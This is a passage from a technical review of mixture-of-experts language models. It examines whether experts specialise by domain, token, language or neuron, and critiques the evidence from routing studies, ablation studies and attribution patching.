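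Routing depended most strongly on individual tokens. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whichever word it ended, and "an" did so whether it was an article or part of "another". Expert 31 received "can", "will" and "would", while expert 30 received "have", "has" and "had". Mathematics and code were both often routed to expert 21, which the developers attributed to the "=" signs and line breaks it tended to receive. These patterns formed early in training and persisted after the developers cut the share of code in the data from 52% to 20%.

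By contrast, *OLMoE* (2024) describes clear domain preferences in the model of that name. Each token uses 8 of 64 experts, so with even use each expert would receive 12.5% of a domain's tokens. In narrow domains, many experts received well above or below that share, while tokens from general web text were spread much more evenly. The developers then applied the same count to Mixtral and found every expert close to its even share of 25%, in all layers and domains. The method of counting therefore cannot explain the difference between the two models.

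### Why the early results differ

*OpenMoE* and *OLMoE* both suggest that Mixtral's flat profile comes from *upcycling*, which turns a trained dense model into an MoE model by copying its MLP block into every expert. Experts that start as copies may remain similar, so that routing a given domain to one rather than another makes little difference. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. *OpenMoE* relies on a social media post for the claim that Mistral upcycled Mixtral, and nobody has compared Mixtral with an otherwise identical model trained from scratch.

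The type of router can also matter. *ReMoE* (2024) compares two small models with 8 experts per layer. The one with an ordinary top-$k$ router used most experts about equally across six text sources. The other had a ReLU router, which can select a different number of experts for each token, and one of its middle-layer experts received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange. Eight experts are evidently enough for domain preferences to form, but these three sources share a lot of code and LaTeX markup, so the preference could again be for vocabulary.

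OpenMoE's finding that routing ignores context does not hold for all models. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared "apple" in everyday and coding contexts, gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts in the first layer but different ones later. The same happened with a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. Wang and colleagues suggest that OpenMoE was undertrained, and its 8-billion-parameter version scored only about 26% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. But the OpenMoE developers found the same dependence on single tokens in DeepSeek-MoE.

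*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compares expert choices across pieces of code generated from the same prompt. Different tokens in a similar context shared more experts in a middle layer than in the first layer. The Jaccard index of their experts was about 0.22 in the middle layer and 0.09 in the first, compared with about 0.016 expected by chance.

Lasy and colleagues measured how well vocabulary predicts routing using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted. Each expert in these two models processes about 12.5% of tokens, so predicting selection for every token would score about 0.22.

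| Information used to predict expert choice | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features of the hidden state | 0.74 | 0.73 |

In OLMoE, the current token alone predicts much of the expert choice. In the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, it does barely better than the trivial predictor, although it reaches 0.47 in layer 4. The influence of vocabulary therefore varies with both model and depth, and a study that records one layer of one model can easily overestimate or underestimate it.

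### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the same small group of experts dominates in every domain. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and law and business. For each domain and layer, they averaged the routing weights and selected the $k$ experts with the highest averages, where $k$ is the number of experts the model normally uses per token. They then compared these sets between domains.

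| Model | Experts per token | Mean Jaccard index | Lowest | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

An index of 0.87 means that two domains share about 93% of their top experts, or between seven and eight out of eight.

To find a layer's *standing committee*, Wang, Xu and colleagues started with the experts that ranked in the top $k$ in at least eight of the nine domains. They kept an expert only if no other candidate's rank was both better on average and steadier. The committees had one to five members, and those with two to five members accounted for up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight. In other layers, the committee's share was as low as 14%.

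Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret the committees' small size as a sign of centralisation, particularly because committees are hardly larger in a model with 128 experts than in one with 64. But the selection rule would produce small committees anyway. If average rank and steadiness were unrelated, the rule would keep an average of about 2.7 out of 8 candidates, and 8 is the number of experts that OLMoE and Qwen select per token. Membership also changes with the number of experts used per token. When the researchers reduced this number in OLMoE from 8 to 6, only 39% of the original members remained, and at 4 only 17% did.

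The high overlap between domains is more informative than committee size, but it may largely reflect the study's use of the last token, where the model is always about to produce an answer letter. OLMoE's developers counted all tokens and found fairly even use of experts on general web text. In the last layer, OLMoE's committee of three experts carried 44% of the weight, compared with the 4.7% it would carry if all experts were weighted equally. If the committee were that dominant at every token, it would be hard to reconcile with the developers' finding.

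Wang, Xu and colleagues also looked at which tokens activate the committee. Words such as "what", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, whereas chemical symbols and financial terms did not. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning and grammar, while other experts handle knowledge. However, they counted a token only if it activated an expert repeatedly in at least three domains. Chemical symbols rarely occur in three domains, so they were unlikely to qualify regardless of how the router assigned them.

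The check on web text, from the C4 collection, covers only DeepSeek-V2-Lite and groups 1,000 texts by language, so it does not compare subjects. Committees of one to four experts again appeared, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight, but their members were mostly different. Across the 14 reported layers, only 8 of the 28 committee places went to an expert that was also on the same layer's MMLU committee. Random committees of these sizes would produce about one such match in total, so there is some continuity, and small shifts in rank may explain some of the changes. Still, the appendix gives much stronger evidence that routing weight tends to concentrate in a few experts than that a fixed group serves every kind of text.

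The C4 figures are also inconsistent in 12 of the 14 layers. The ratio of the average committee member's weight to the average non-member's can be calculated from the committee's size and share of the weight, but the reported ratios in these layers don't match the calculation. In layer 8, for example, two experts that together carry 35.6% of the weight should give a ratio of 17.1, but the table lists 27.1. The MMLU figures for the same model do match.

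Finally, Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time, so that the router had to use other experts.

| Blocked committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

These effects are large for committees of one to three experts, but without a matched control they don't show that committee members are special. They also don't show that the model lost its ability to reason. With layer 26's committee blocked, only about 5% of the model's answers were correct, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost knowledge would guess, so the damage probably affected how it selects or writes the answer letter.

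### Three counterintuitive cases

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick accept that sequences from different domains tend to use different experts, but argue that the pattern becomes hard to interpret in single problems, generated answers or late layers.

Their first case uses 30 problems from a mathematics competition and solutions written by 60 models. They fed these solutions to three MoE models and compared the sets of experts that accounted for 80% of use in each text. For solutions to the same problem written by different models, the sets had a Jaccard index of about 0.6. The overlap was about the same for solutions to different problems written by the same model, and far higher for repeated solutions to one problem by one model. So the way a model writes seems to affect routing as much as the problem does.

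The value of 0.6 is hard to judge by itself because the paper does not give the sizes of the sets. The chance level depends heavily on them:

| Share of all experts in each set | Chance Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.67 |

Different writers' solutions would overlap no more than random sets if the sets contained three quarters of the experts, but the overlap would be more than four times chance if they contained a quarter. Comparing groups of solutions is therefore more useful than the overlap value itself. All the texts are competition mathematics, so the experiment shows variety within one domain but not how mathematics compares with law or medicine.

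In the second case, they gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related requests. One pair consisted of requests to explain different concepts in the same style, another of requests to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and a third of requests to solve competition problems in different languages. While the model processed the prompts, expert use was nearly identical within each pair. During generation, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, which could not be predicted from the prompt. Length cannot explain the drop, since longer texts tend to have more similar expert profiles. Recording expert use on the prompt alone can miss most of the difference between two tasks.

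In the third case, gpt-oss-20b used almost exactly the same experts in its later layers for a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested the extent of this overlap by keeping only the 12 of 32 experts used most on a single handwritten paragraph. When they did this in the last two layers, the model's prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts from four topics. It rose substantially on generated answers, so the removed experts were still important for generating them.

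They suspect this happens because gpt-oss-20b starts its answers in nearly the same way whatever the prompt, with a short phrase such as "We need to". The late hidden states may reflect the upcoming output more than the input text. Two observations support this idea. The similarity decreased when they removed the chat template, and an instruction-tuned model without a reasoning stage did not show a comparable effect. This would also help explain why the standing committee looks much the same for chemistry and law.

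### One domain per expert, or many small ones

Lasy and colleagues distinguish two ways experts could specialise. Each expert might handle one coherent domain, such as medical text (the *domain specialisation hypothesis*), or a collection of unrelated micro-domains (the *superposed specialisation hypothesis*). One expert in their study responded both to C preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

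They give two reasons to expect mixed experts. First, micro-domains that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as sparse features can share a neuron in superposition. Anatomy and diseases often occur in the same passage, so they would compete for the same neurons if they shared an expert. Second, load balancing over small batches pushes the router to spread the tokens of one subject over many experts. These arguments make mixed experts plausible but don't show that real models have them.

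To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that most helped each expert get selected. They used a gradient to estimate how much each feature added to the *routing margin*, the gap between an expert's score and the score it has to beat to enter the top $k$. A language model then described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

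If an expert had one coherent domain, they reasoned, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. If the features were unrelated, the expected number of clusters would be

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6.$$

The observed averages were 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. An expert that drew its features at random from only 14 or 15 of the 50 clusters would produce about the same averages. Experts therefore cover much more than a single cluster but have some thematic focus.

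The prediction that each expert's features fall into exactly one cluster is stricter than the domain hypothesis requires. With 50 clusters, anatomy, diseases and medical procedures could easily fall into three different ones, so even a purely medical expert would count as diverse. The chance level also assumes clusters of equal size, and would be lower if their sizes were unequal. Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert, which may change how varied each expert's set of features looks. A stronger test would count an expert's clusters and also measure how close they are to each other.

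They also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For expert $E$ and source $u$ they computed a *routing preference*, which can be written in two equivalent ways:

$$\frac{p(u \mid E)}{p(u)} = \frac{p(E \mid u)}{p(E)}.$$

The left side is the source's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. The right side is how often tokens from the source go to the expert, compared with tokens from the average text. A value of 1 means no preference. The values clustered tightly around 1 in early, middle and late layers, although some experts had strong peaks for sources such as GitHub or arXiv. If each expert belonged to one source, most values would be near 0 and a few would be very high.

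This is good evidence against exclusive experts but weaker evidence against moderate preferences, because the plot weights every expert-source pair equally, so a few real specialists would hardly change its shape. Zhou and colleagues found such moderate preferences. The experts with a disproportionate number of a domain's neurons received 4 to 26 percentage points more of that domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens.

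### Languages

Language is the clearest kind of domain, since people readily agree on whether a text is in Swahili or German. Translation also lets researchers change the language while keeping the content fixed, which they can't do when comparing subjects. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B on 900 reading-comprehension items translated into each language.

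Related languages used similar experts. In the last layer, expert use for Russian resembled that for Ukrainian, and expert use for Japanese resembled that for both forms of written Chinese. Expert use was most alike across languages in the middle layers and least alike near the input and the output. This is consistent with early layers processing the words of a particular language, middle layers processing the content that translations share, and late layers preparing the next word in the right language. Shared vocabulary and script could produce much of the similarity between related languages, so the result does not show that routing depends on language family itself.

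Chen and colleagues then looked for experts exclusive to one language. For each of ten languages, they took the 15 most-used experts in a layer and called an expert exclusive if that language accounted for more than 40% of its use, with each language weighted equally. Such experts were common in early and late layers and rare in the middle. French, German and other widely used languages had few of them. This may partly reflect the choice of languages, because an expert used equally for French, Spanish and German would be exclusive to none of them, while Swahili had no close relative in the sample.

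They blocked these experts in five early, five middle or five late layers, and compared the effect with that of blocking other languages' experts, a control the committee study lacked.

Blocking a language's own early experts harmed the less common languages most. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8% in Swahili and from 84.8% to 53.6% in Bengali, but only from 92.8% to 92.0% in English. Blocking other languages' experts usually had little effect, but blocking Bengali's early experts lowered Swahili accuracy to 34.4%. Some experts labelled exclusive evidently mattered to other languages too.

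Blocking French's exclusive experts in the late layers, by contrast, raised French accuracy slightly, from 86.4% to 88.0%, but cut the share of answers written consistently in French from 88.0% to 3.6%. That share stayed at 87.9% on average when other languages' late experts were blocked. The model could still solve the problems but rarely kept to French. Blocking experts in the middle layers hardly changed anything, but those layers had few exclusive experts to block, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

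Among the recordings of expert choice, these results are the best evidence for coupling because they combine a clear label, matched content and a test of specificity. They may not extend to subjects such as medicine and law, because English texts on those two subjects share most of their grammar and common words, while Bengali and French share almost none.

Lasy and colleagues point out that an expert that often processes Spanish may mostly process other text. Blocking it would harm the model's Spanish whether or not most of the text it processes is Spanish.

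### Which accounts fit together

A domain's tokens can go disproportionately to one expert even when most of that expert's tokens come from other domains. Suppose Python code makes up 4% of all tokens, and an expert that processes 12.5% of all tokens receives half of the Python ones. Python tokens are then four times as likely as the average token to go to this expert, but they make up only 16% of the tokens it processes, since $0.5 \times 0.04 / 0.125 = 0.16$. The same expert can therefore be called a Python expert based on its share of Python tokens, or mixed based on the makeup of all the tokens it receives.

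Routing by vocabulary is also compatible with domain preferences. Some of a domain's routing profile comes from its characteristic words, particularly in early layers, and some comes from context in later layers. Context influences routing in gpt-oss-20b but may have almost no influence in OpenMoE.

A model can have a core of shared experts alongside more selective ones. Even at the last token of a multiple-choice question, where overlap is highest, two domains differ by roughly half an expert per layer. Over Qwen's 48 layers, this is about 27 of 384 selections, which could be enough to tell the domains apart. The stronger claim that a fixed committee of experts dominates on any text conflicts with OLMoE's even use of experts and with the different committees on C4. Recording expert choices at every position of the MMLU prompts would show how much of the committee comes from the last token.

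The recorded choices are compatible with a weak link between domains and experts, in which a domain changes how likely each of many experts is to be used, and those experts also serve other domains. They contradict the stronger idea that each expert has one domain to itself.

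## Neurons inside experts and routes across layers

A whole expert may be the wrong unit for finding domain pathways. An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons and could use some for medicine and others for law. Recording only which experts are chosen would then show the two domains overlapping, even though they use different neurons. A token also passes through experts in several layers, so two domains could use the same experts in different combinations across layers.

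### Domains within experts

Zhou and colleagues examined single neurons in six MoE models: four Qwen models, GLM-4.7-Flash and OLMoE. They scored each neuron by combining its activation, the length of its output vector and the routing weight of its expert. They used nine groups of text: conversation, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as both free-form text and multiple-choice questions, and code as free-form text only. For each group, they selected the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer using a sample of 64 documents, then repeated the selection with a second sample.

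| Model | Shared within a group | Shared between groups | Most that routing alone would allow between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% | 48.5% |
| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 39.9% |

Random sets would share 6.25%. Overlap was also higher within groups than between them when the sets contained 1%, 3.125% or 12.5% of the neurons. Each set combines activity from 64 documents, so it describes the neurons used across a domain, and two individual medical texts may share far fewer. Both samples of a group also come from the same few datasets, so similar style could explain some of the overlap within groups.

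Two samples of a group share 66.1% of their selected neurons in Qwen3 and 57.8% in Qwen1.5. Shared experts explain only part of this overlap. If each expert kept its number of selected neurons but the neurons were chosen at random, the samples would share only 37.7% and 17.7%.

The last column of the table tests whether routing could explain the differences between groups. It gives the overlap that would result if every expert ranked its neurons in the same order for every group. The observed overlap is well below this value in all six models, but sampling noise accounts for some of the gap, since even two samples from the same group do not match fully.

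A rough correction is to multiply the routing-only figure by the overlap within groups. For Qwen3 this gives 0.661 × 28.9%, or 19.1%, compared with an observed 16.3%. The difference is much larger in Qwen1.5 (28.0% corrected, 15.2% observed), but only about one percentage point in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. The correction is probably too large, because samples from one group also differ a little in the experts they use. Still, the evidence that domains use different neurons within shared experts is stronger for some models than for others.

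Neurons in experts that process more tokens tend to score higher because the score sums each neuron's contribution over tokens. When Zhou and colleagues measured the contribution per token instead, the gap between the two kinds of overlap fell from 43–51 percentage points to 27–40. Routing therefore produces part of the gap, but most of it remains.

Vocabulary also affects which neurons activate. Counting only the few token types that occurred in every sample doubled the overlap between groups in OLMoE to 48%. But the overlap within groups also rose, and the gap between the two remained at 74% to 91% of its original size across the six models. The same common tokens thus activate different neurons in medical text than in code, and only their context can explain the difference.

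### Subject and format

Most subjects appeared in two formats, which also makes it possible to test whether the neurons depend on subject or format. The table shows the published overlaps averaged over all six models and all four selection rates. The chance level for these averages is about 6%.

| Two samples with | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, same format | 67% | 61% |
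| Different subject, same format | 21% | 15% |

Neuron overlap was 35% between samples with the same subject but different formats, higher than between samples with the same format but different subjects. Both factors matter, but subject seems to matter more.

Language exaggerates this difference because Chinese counts as a subject here. In OLMoE, the two Chinese groups overlapped most, at 61% for a selection rate of 6.25%. But in the other five models, the two medical groups, both in English, overlapped most, at 41% to 52%.

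### Mixed experts with unequal shares

These results help resolve the dispute over whether routing depends on domains. Between 28% and 40% of a group's selected neurons belonged to that group alone. Zhou and colleagues called an expert enriched for a group if it held significantly more of these exclusive neurons than expected from its size in the pool. In Qwen3, about 16% of a layer's experts were enriched for any given group, and they held 83% of that group's exclusive neurons.

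Since there are nine groups, the average expert in Qwen3 was enriched for about 1.5 of them. This average is between 1.2 and 2.1 in all six models. Medicine's neurons are therefore concentrated in certain experts, but those experts often also hold a large share of another group's neurons.

Routing partly follows these shares. On new text, the experts enriched for a group received 40% of that group's expert selections in Qwen3, compared with 14% of the selections for other groups. In Qwen1.5 the figures were 27% and 23%. Expert choices alone would therefore show hardly any domain preference in Qwen1.5, even though its groups used neurons nearly as distinct as those in Qwen3.

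Part of the agreement between neurons and routing comes from how the score is calculated. An expert that receives many medical tokens accumulates high medical scores, which makes it more likely to be enriched for medicine. The median correlation between enrichment and routing preference was 0.37 to 0.67 with the original score, depending on the model, but 0.16 to 0.38 with the contribution per token. Experts tend to receive tokens from the domains whose neurons they hold, but less strongly than the original figures suggest.

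### Removing a domain's neurons

To test whether the model needs these neurons, Zhou and colleagues switched off the top 10% of neurons for one group at a time. They compared the damage with that from removing a random 10%. The results for Qwen3 are typical of the large effects on code and mathematics:

| Test | Intact | Random 10% removed | Matching group's top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.2% | 84.1% | 0.0% |
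| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 0.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 96.0% | 93.4% | 0.4% |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 83.4% | 80.9% | 29.7% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 69.2% | 62.8% | 36.0% |

The last column uses the neurons for free-form text. Across all models and tests, removing the matching group's neurons did more damage than random removal in 94 of 96 comparisons. In the two exceptions, Qwen1.5 scored higher on PubMedQA after the removal. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions, and removing the neurons changed which answer it gave most often without changing its medical knowledge.

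The experiment shows that each group's neurons are causally important, but not that they are specific to that group's tasks, because it tested them only on matching tasks. Two groups share 22% to 31% of their neurons at a selection rate of 12.5%, so the removed 10% must include many neurons that other groups use. A model that can no longer write coherent text would also score zero in programming. Running the programming tests after removing the medical neurons would distinguish a specific loss of programming ability from general damage to the model.

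A pruning experiment gives some evidence that different kinds of task need partly different neurons, with format mattering more than subject. Zhou and colleagues kept only half of the neurons in Qwen3's routed experts. When they chose that half using eleven groups of text, including law and finance, the model solved 4% of the tasks in MBPP, another programming test. When they used only the five free-form groups, it solved 66.8%, but its performance on multiple-choice tests fell from over 90% of the original model's to 80%.

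### Are neurons in experts easier to interpret?

If an expert processes only some of the tokens, its neurons may need to represent fewer unrelated features. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested this in *The Expert Strikes Back* by comparing neurons in MoE and dense models, using 12 models and 58 concepts. The concepts included parts of speech, programming constructs and elements of LaTeX, a markup language for mathematics.

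For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They picked the $k$ neurons whose average activations differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron is enough to recognise a concept, the concept need not be spread over many neurons. They repeated this for every layer, and for every expert in the MoE models, and reported the best result.

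The MoE models often achieved nearly the highest possible score with a single neuron, while the dense models did much worse. OLMoE also outperformed the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

However, their procedure favours MoE models. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its layers, so its best result is chosen from far more candidates than in a dense model with one MLP block per layer. Each expert was also tested only on tokens that the router sent to it. If routing were even, an OLMoE expert would receive about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, with about 156 of them in the test set. The best result from 1,024 such small tests is likely to be partly luck. Qwen3 has six times as many experts with half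 as many tokens each, so the same problem could contribute to the apparent benefit of sparser routing.

Filtering by the router can also change the proportion of tokens that are examples of the concept. A classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.67 if half the tokens are examples, but 0.95 if 90% are. In the second case, a neuron's high score would mostly reflect the router's selection of tokens. Choosing the expert on separate data and giving the dense model the same filtered tokens would make the comparison fairer.

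The test also cannot show that the neuron it finds for a concept responds only to that concept. A neuron for LaTeX brackets that also responds to cooking terms would score well as long as few of the non-examples were about cooking.

### What a single expert does

Herbst and colleagues also studied what whole experts do. For each expert, they found the 20 text sequences in which it made its largest contributions to the residual stream, and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model then tried to use the description to distinguish ten texts in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8.

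The descriptions suggest that experts have roles narrower than a domain. One expert in OLMoE continues chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine", another handles patent and legal citations, and a third closes brackets in LaTeX. Herbst and colleagues therefore describe experts as specialists in small tasks.

This seems to conflict with Lasy and colleagues' finding that experts serve many unrelated micro-domains, but the two studies sampled experts differently. The 20 sequences with the largest contributions can share a theme even if the expert mostly processes other text.

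As a further check, Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. Most of these experts were among the eight that contributed most to the expected next word on their matching prompts. On prompts written for other experts, the router left a given expert out about 80% of the time. The 80% figure alone is not evidence of selectivity, because OLMoE leaves any given expert out for 87.5% of tokens on average. The contrast with the matching prompts is more informative.

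To measure specialization without descriptions, Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens, then compared the clusters that each expert promotes in its output with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts differed from the average much more when the clusters were fine, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. But they measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can never increase when clusters are merged, so finer clusters will generally give higher values whatever the experts do. The increase alone is therefore not evidence for narrow tasks, though its size may still be meaningful.

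### Expert paths

The longer unit is a token's route through several layers. An *expert path* is the sequence

$$(e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_L),$$

where $e_l$ is the expert with the highest router score in layer $l$. This ignores the other experts that the token uses, but it gives every token exactly one path. With $N$ experts per layer there are $N^L$ possible paths.

In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded paths in a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. They report that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths. That would be true of any model of this size, because the 7.18 million tokens in their sample could use at most 7.18 million paths.

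Their counts show very little clustering. The tokens followed 6.26 million different paths, or one path for every 1.15 tokens, so at least 5.3 million tokens (74%) had a path that no other token in the sample shared. The entropy of the paths, which measures how evenly tokens spread over them, was 22.2 bits, close to the maximum of 22.8 bits for a sample of this size. A few paths recur often, and Gu and colleagues found that some of these mostly process punctuation, names or verbs of speech, but most tokens do not follow these common paths.

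A model may not need so many paths, however. In a version whose layers share router parameters, Gu and colleagues identified the most frequent paths after 1.25% of training and allowed only those from then on. Average accuracy on eight tests was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, compared with 48.7% without a restriction. This shows that a model can learn to work with 500 paths, but it doesn't show that an ordinary model uses so few.

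Shorter paths recur more often. Ye and colleagues followed about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that took the same path. Each layer has 32 experts, so about 35 trillion paths through these nine layers are possible. If the tokens were spread evenly and at random, only one or two pairs would share a path. Instead, Ye and colleagues found thousands of groups with a clear common meaning. One contained English and Chinese words for exhibitions, another brand names, and a third words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

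The same token can also take different routes. Ye and colleagues compared the routes of 500 colons in Qwen3 that introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code. The routes differed visibly between the three uses. Language models had written the text for this purpose, so contexts within each use may have been more alike than in ordinary text. The result is still good evidence that routes depend on context.

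### Coherent paths or just small groups?

Narrow groups tend to be coherent however one forms them. Suppose text covers 50 topics and each expert handles 11 of them, roughly the variety that Lasy and colleagues found. If each layer combines topics independently, knowing a token's expert in one layer leaves about 10 possible topics besides the token's own. Knowing its experts in two layers leaves about 2.0 on average, and in three layers about 0.4. Three experts that are each hard to interpret can therefore jointly identify a single topic, so a coherent path may require nothing more than mixed experts.

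As a control, Ye and colleagues sorted tokens in each of the nine layers into 32 clusters, using only the part of the hidden state that can affect the router, only the remainder, or the complete hidden state. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers and asked a language model whether the groups were interpretable.

| Part of the hidden state | Interpretable groups | Different tokens per ten sampled |
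|---|---|---|
| Can affect the router | At least 95% | 4.3 |
| Cannot affect the router | At least 95% | 1.1 |
| Complete hidden state | At least 95% | 1.4 |

Almost all the groups were interpretable, regardless of which part they came from. The control does not support the abstract's claim that groups based on the router's part are more monosemantic. Coherence seems to come from dividing the tokens finely, with or without a router.

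The last column shows that groups based on the other two parts consisted mostly of one repeated token, while those based on the router's part combined different words with a similar function. The router thus appears to be insensitive to some differences in wording that the full hidden state preserves. However, the part that affects the router has far fewer dimensions, and any part that small might lose information about exact words. Repeating the control with random parts of the same size would show whether this result is specific to the router's directions.

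Even if they are, the paths reflect tokens more than domains. A group of brand names can include words from business news, sports reports and advertisements, while the word "the" in a medical text may follow the same path as in a legal one. Evidence for coupling would require two medical texts to share more paths than a medical text and a legal text do, after accounting for vocabulary. Neither study made that comparison.

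### Predicting later choices

If paths have structure, a token's earlier experts should help predict its later ones. Li, Tahara and Sei (2026), in *Beyond the Previous Layer*, tested this by predicting the router's scores from the experts selected in earlier layers. They report $R^2$, the proportion of variation in the scores that a prediction explains.

| Model and predicted layer | Previous layer only | Previous four layers |
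|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 12 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| JetMoE, layer 12 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| JetMoE, layer 20 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

In OLMoE, using all eleven earlier layers raised the figure only to 0.67. Older choices may help more in JetMoE because it selects only 2 of 8 experts, so the previous layer's choice contains much less information. A small neural network given only the previous layer's choice did hardly better than a linear predictor, so the benefit of older choices does not come from the linear predictor being too simple.

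The router uses only the current hidden state and has no record of the token's path. Each earlier choice gives the researcher another partial view of what that state contains. The test used a single token position in each passage, and all the text came from one collection of Wikipedia articles.

Ye and colleagues obtained a related result by splitting hidden states into the part that determines the current layer's top expert and the part that the current router cannot use. The first part predicted the next layer's top expert about 35% of the time, and the second did so 65% to 75% of the time. A random guess would be right only 1% to 3% of the time in these models, so 35% indicates considerable continuity between layers, although Ye and colleagues conclude that the first part contains almost no information about the next choice.

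Some of this continuity may come from vocabulary. If a word tends to activate certain experts in layer 11 and certain others in layer 12, the first set will predict the second without any further connection between them. In *Semantic Parallelism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted expert choices in DeepSeek-V2-Lite from the current token alone, by picking the experts that token had activated most often. The median F1 score was 1.0 in layers 1, 6 and 11, and 0.83 in layers 16, 21 and 26.

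These values are much higher than the 0.30 to 0.56 that Lasy and colleagues measured in the middle layers of two other models. The difference could be real, but if the median counts every distinct token once, rare tokens would inflate the median, because a token that occurs only once matches its own record perfectly. Researchers could measure how much of the continuity comes from context by testing how much earlier expert choices improve a prediction that already uses the token.

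Neurons in dense models, which have no experts to choose between, also depend on a small part of the earlier computation. Replacing all but a few influential earlier neurons and attention outputs with averages leaves a neuron's activation nearly the same. Doing this in every layer at once hardly changes the model's predictions, as long as the share of replaced inputs is moderate. These sparse links could form separate pathways for different domains, but they could equally form one network that every domain uses. Distinguishing the two would require finding the links separately for different domains, for example mathematical and medical texts, and comparing them.

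## Attribution and ablation experiments

Recordings show which components are active, but not which of them influence the answer. Researchers can estimate this influence with attribution, then disable the components with the highest estimates to check the estimates.

### One pair of prompts, step by step

Attribution patching applies the gradient estimate to a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ as little as possible but have different answers. Han and colleagues illustrate it with subject-verb agreement. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The calculation has three steps:

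1. Run the model on both prompts and store every neuron's activations.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers "are" on the original prompt, as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The gradient gives the change in this preference per unit of change in a neuron's activation.
3. Subtract the neuron's activation for "key" from its activation for "keys", and multiply the difference by the gradient.

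Here are three neurons with invented numbers:

| Neuron | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| B | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Neuron A responds to the plural and affects the verb. Neuron B responds to the plural even more strongly, but hardly anything later in the model uses its output to choose the verb. Neuron C affects the verb but doesn't distinguish "keys" from "key". In the models that Han and colleagues studied, this shortcut replaces more than a million separate runs.

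The scores are only estimates, because a gradient describes very small changes and the swap is a large one. Suppose neurons E and F both have an activation of 1 for "keys" and 0 for "key", and a later component adds them but caps the total at 1. On the original prompt the total before the cap is 2, so a small change in E or F has no effect and both neurons score zero. Swapping either one alone would also change nothing, but swapping both would remove the plural signal. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts would give E and F nonzero scores, since the total is below 1 for part of the way. Still, the only direct test of a set of neurons is to change the whole set and run the model again.

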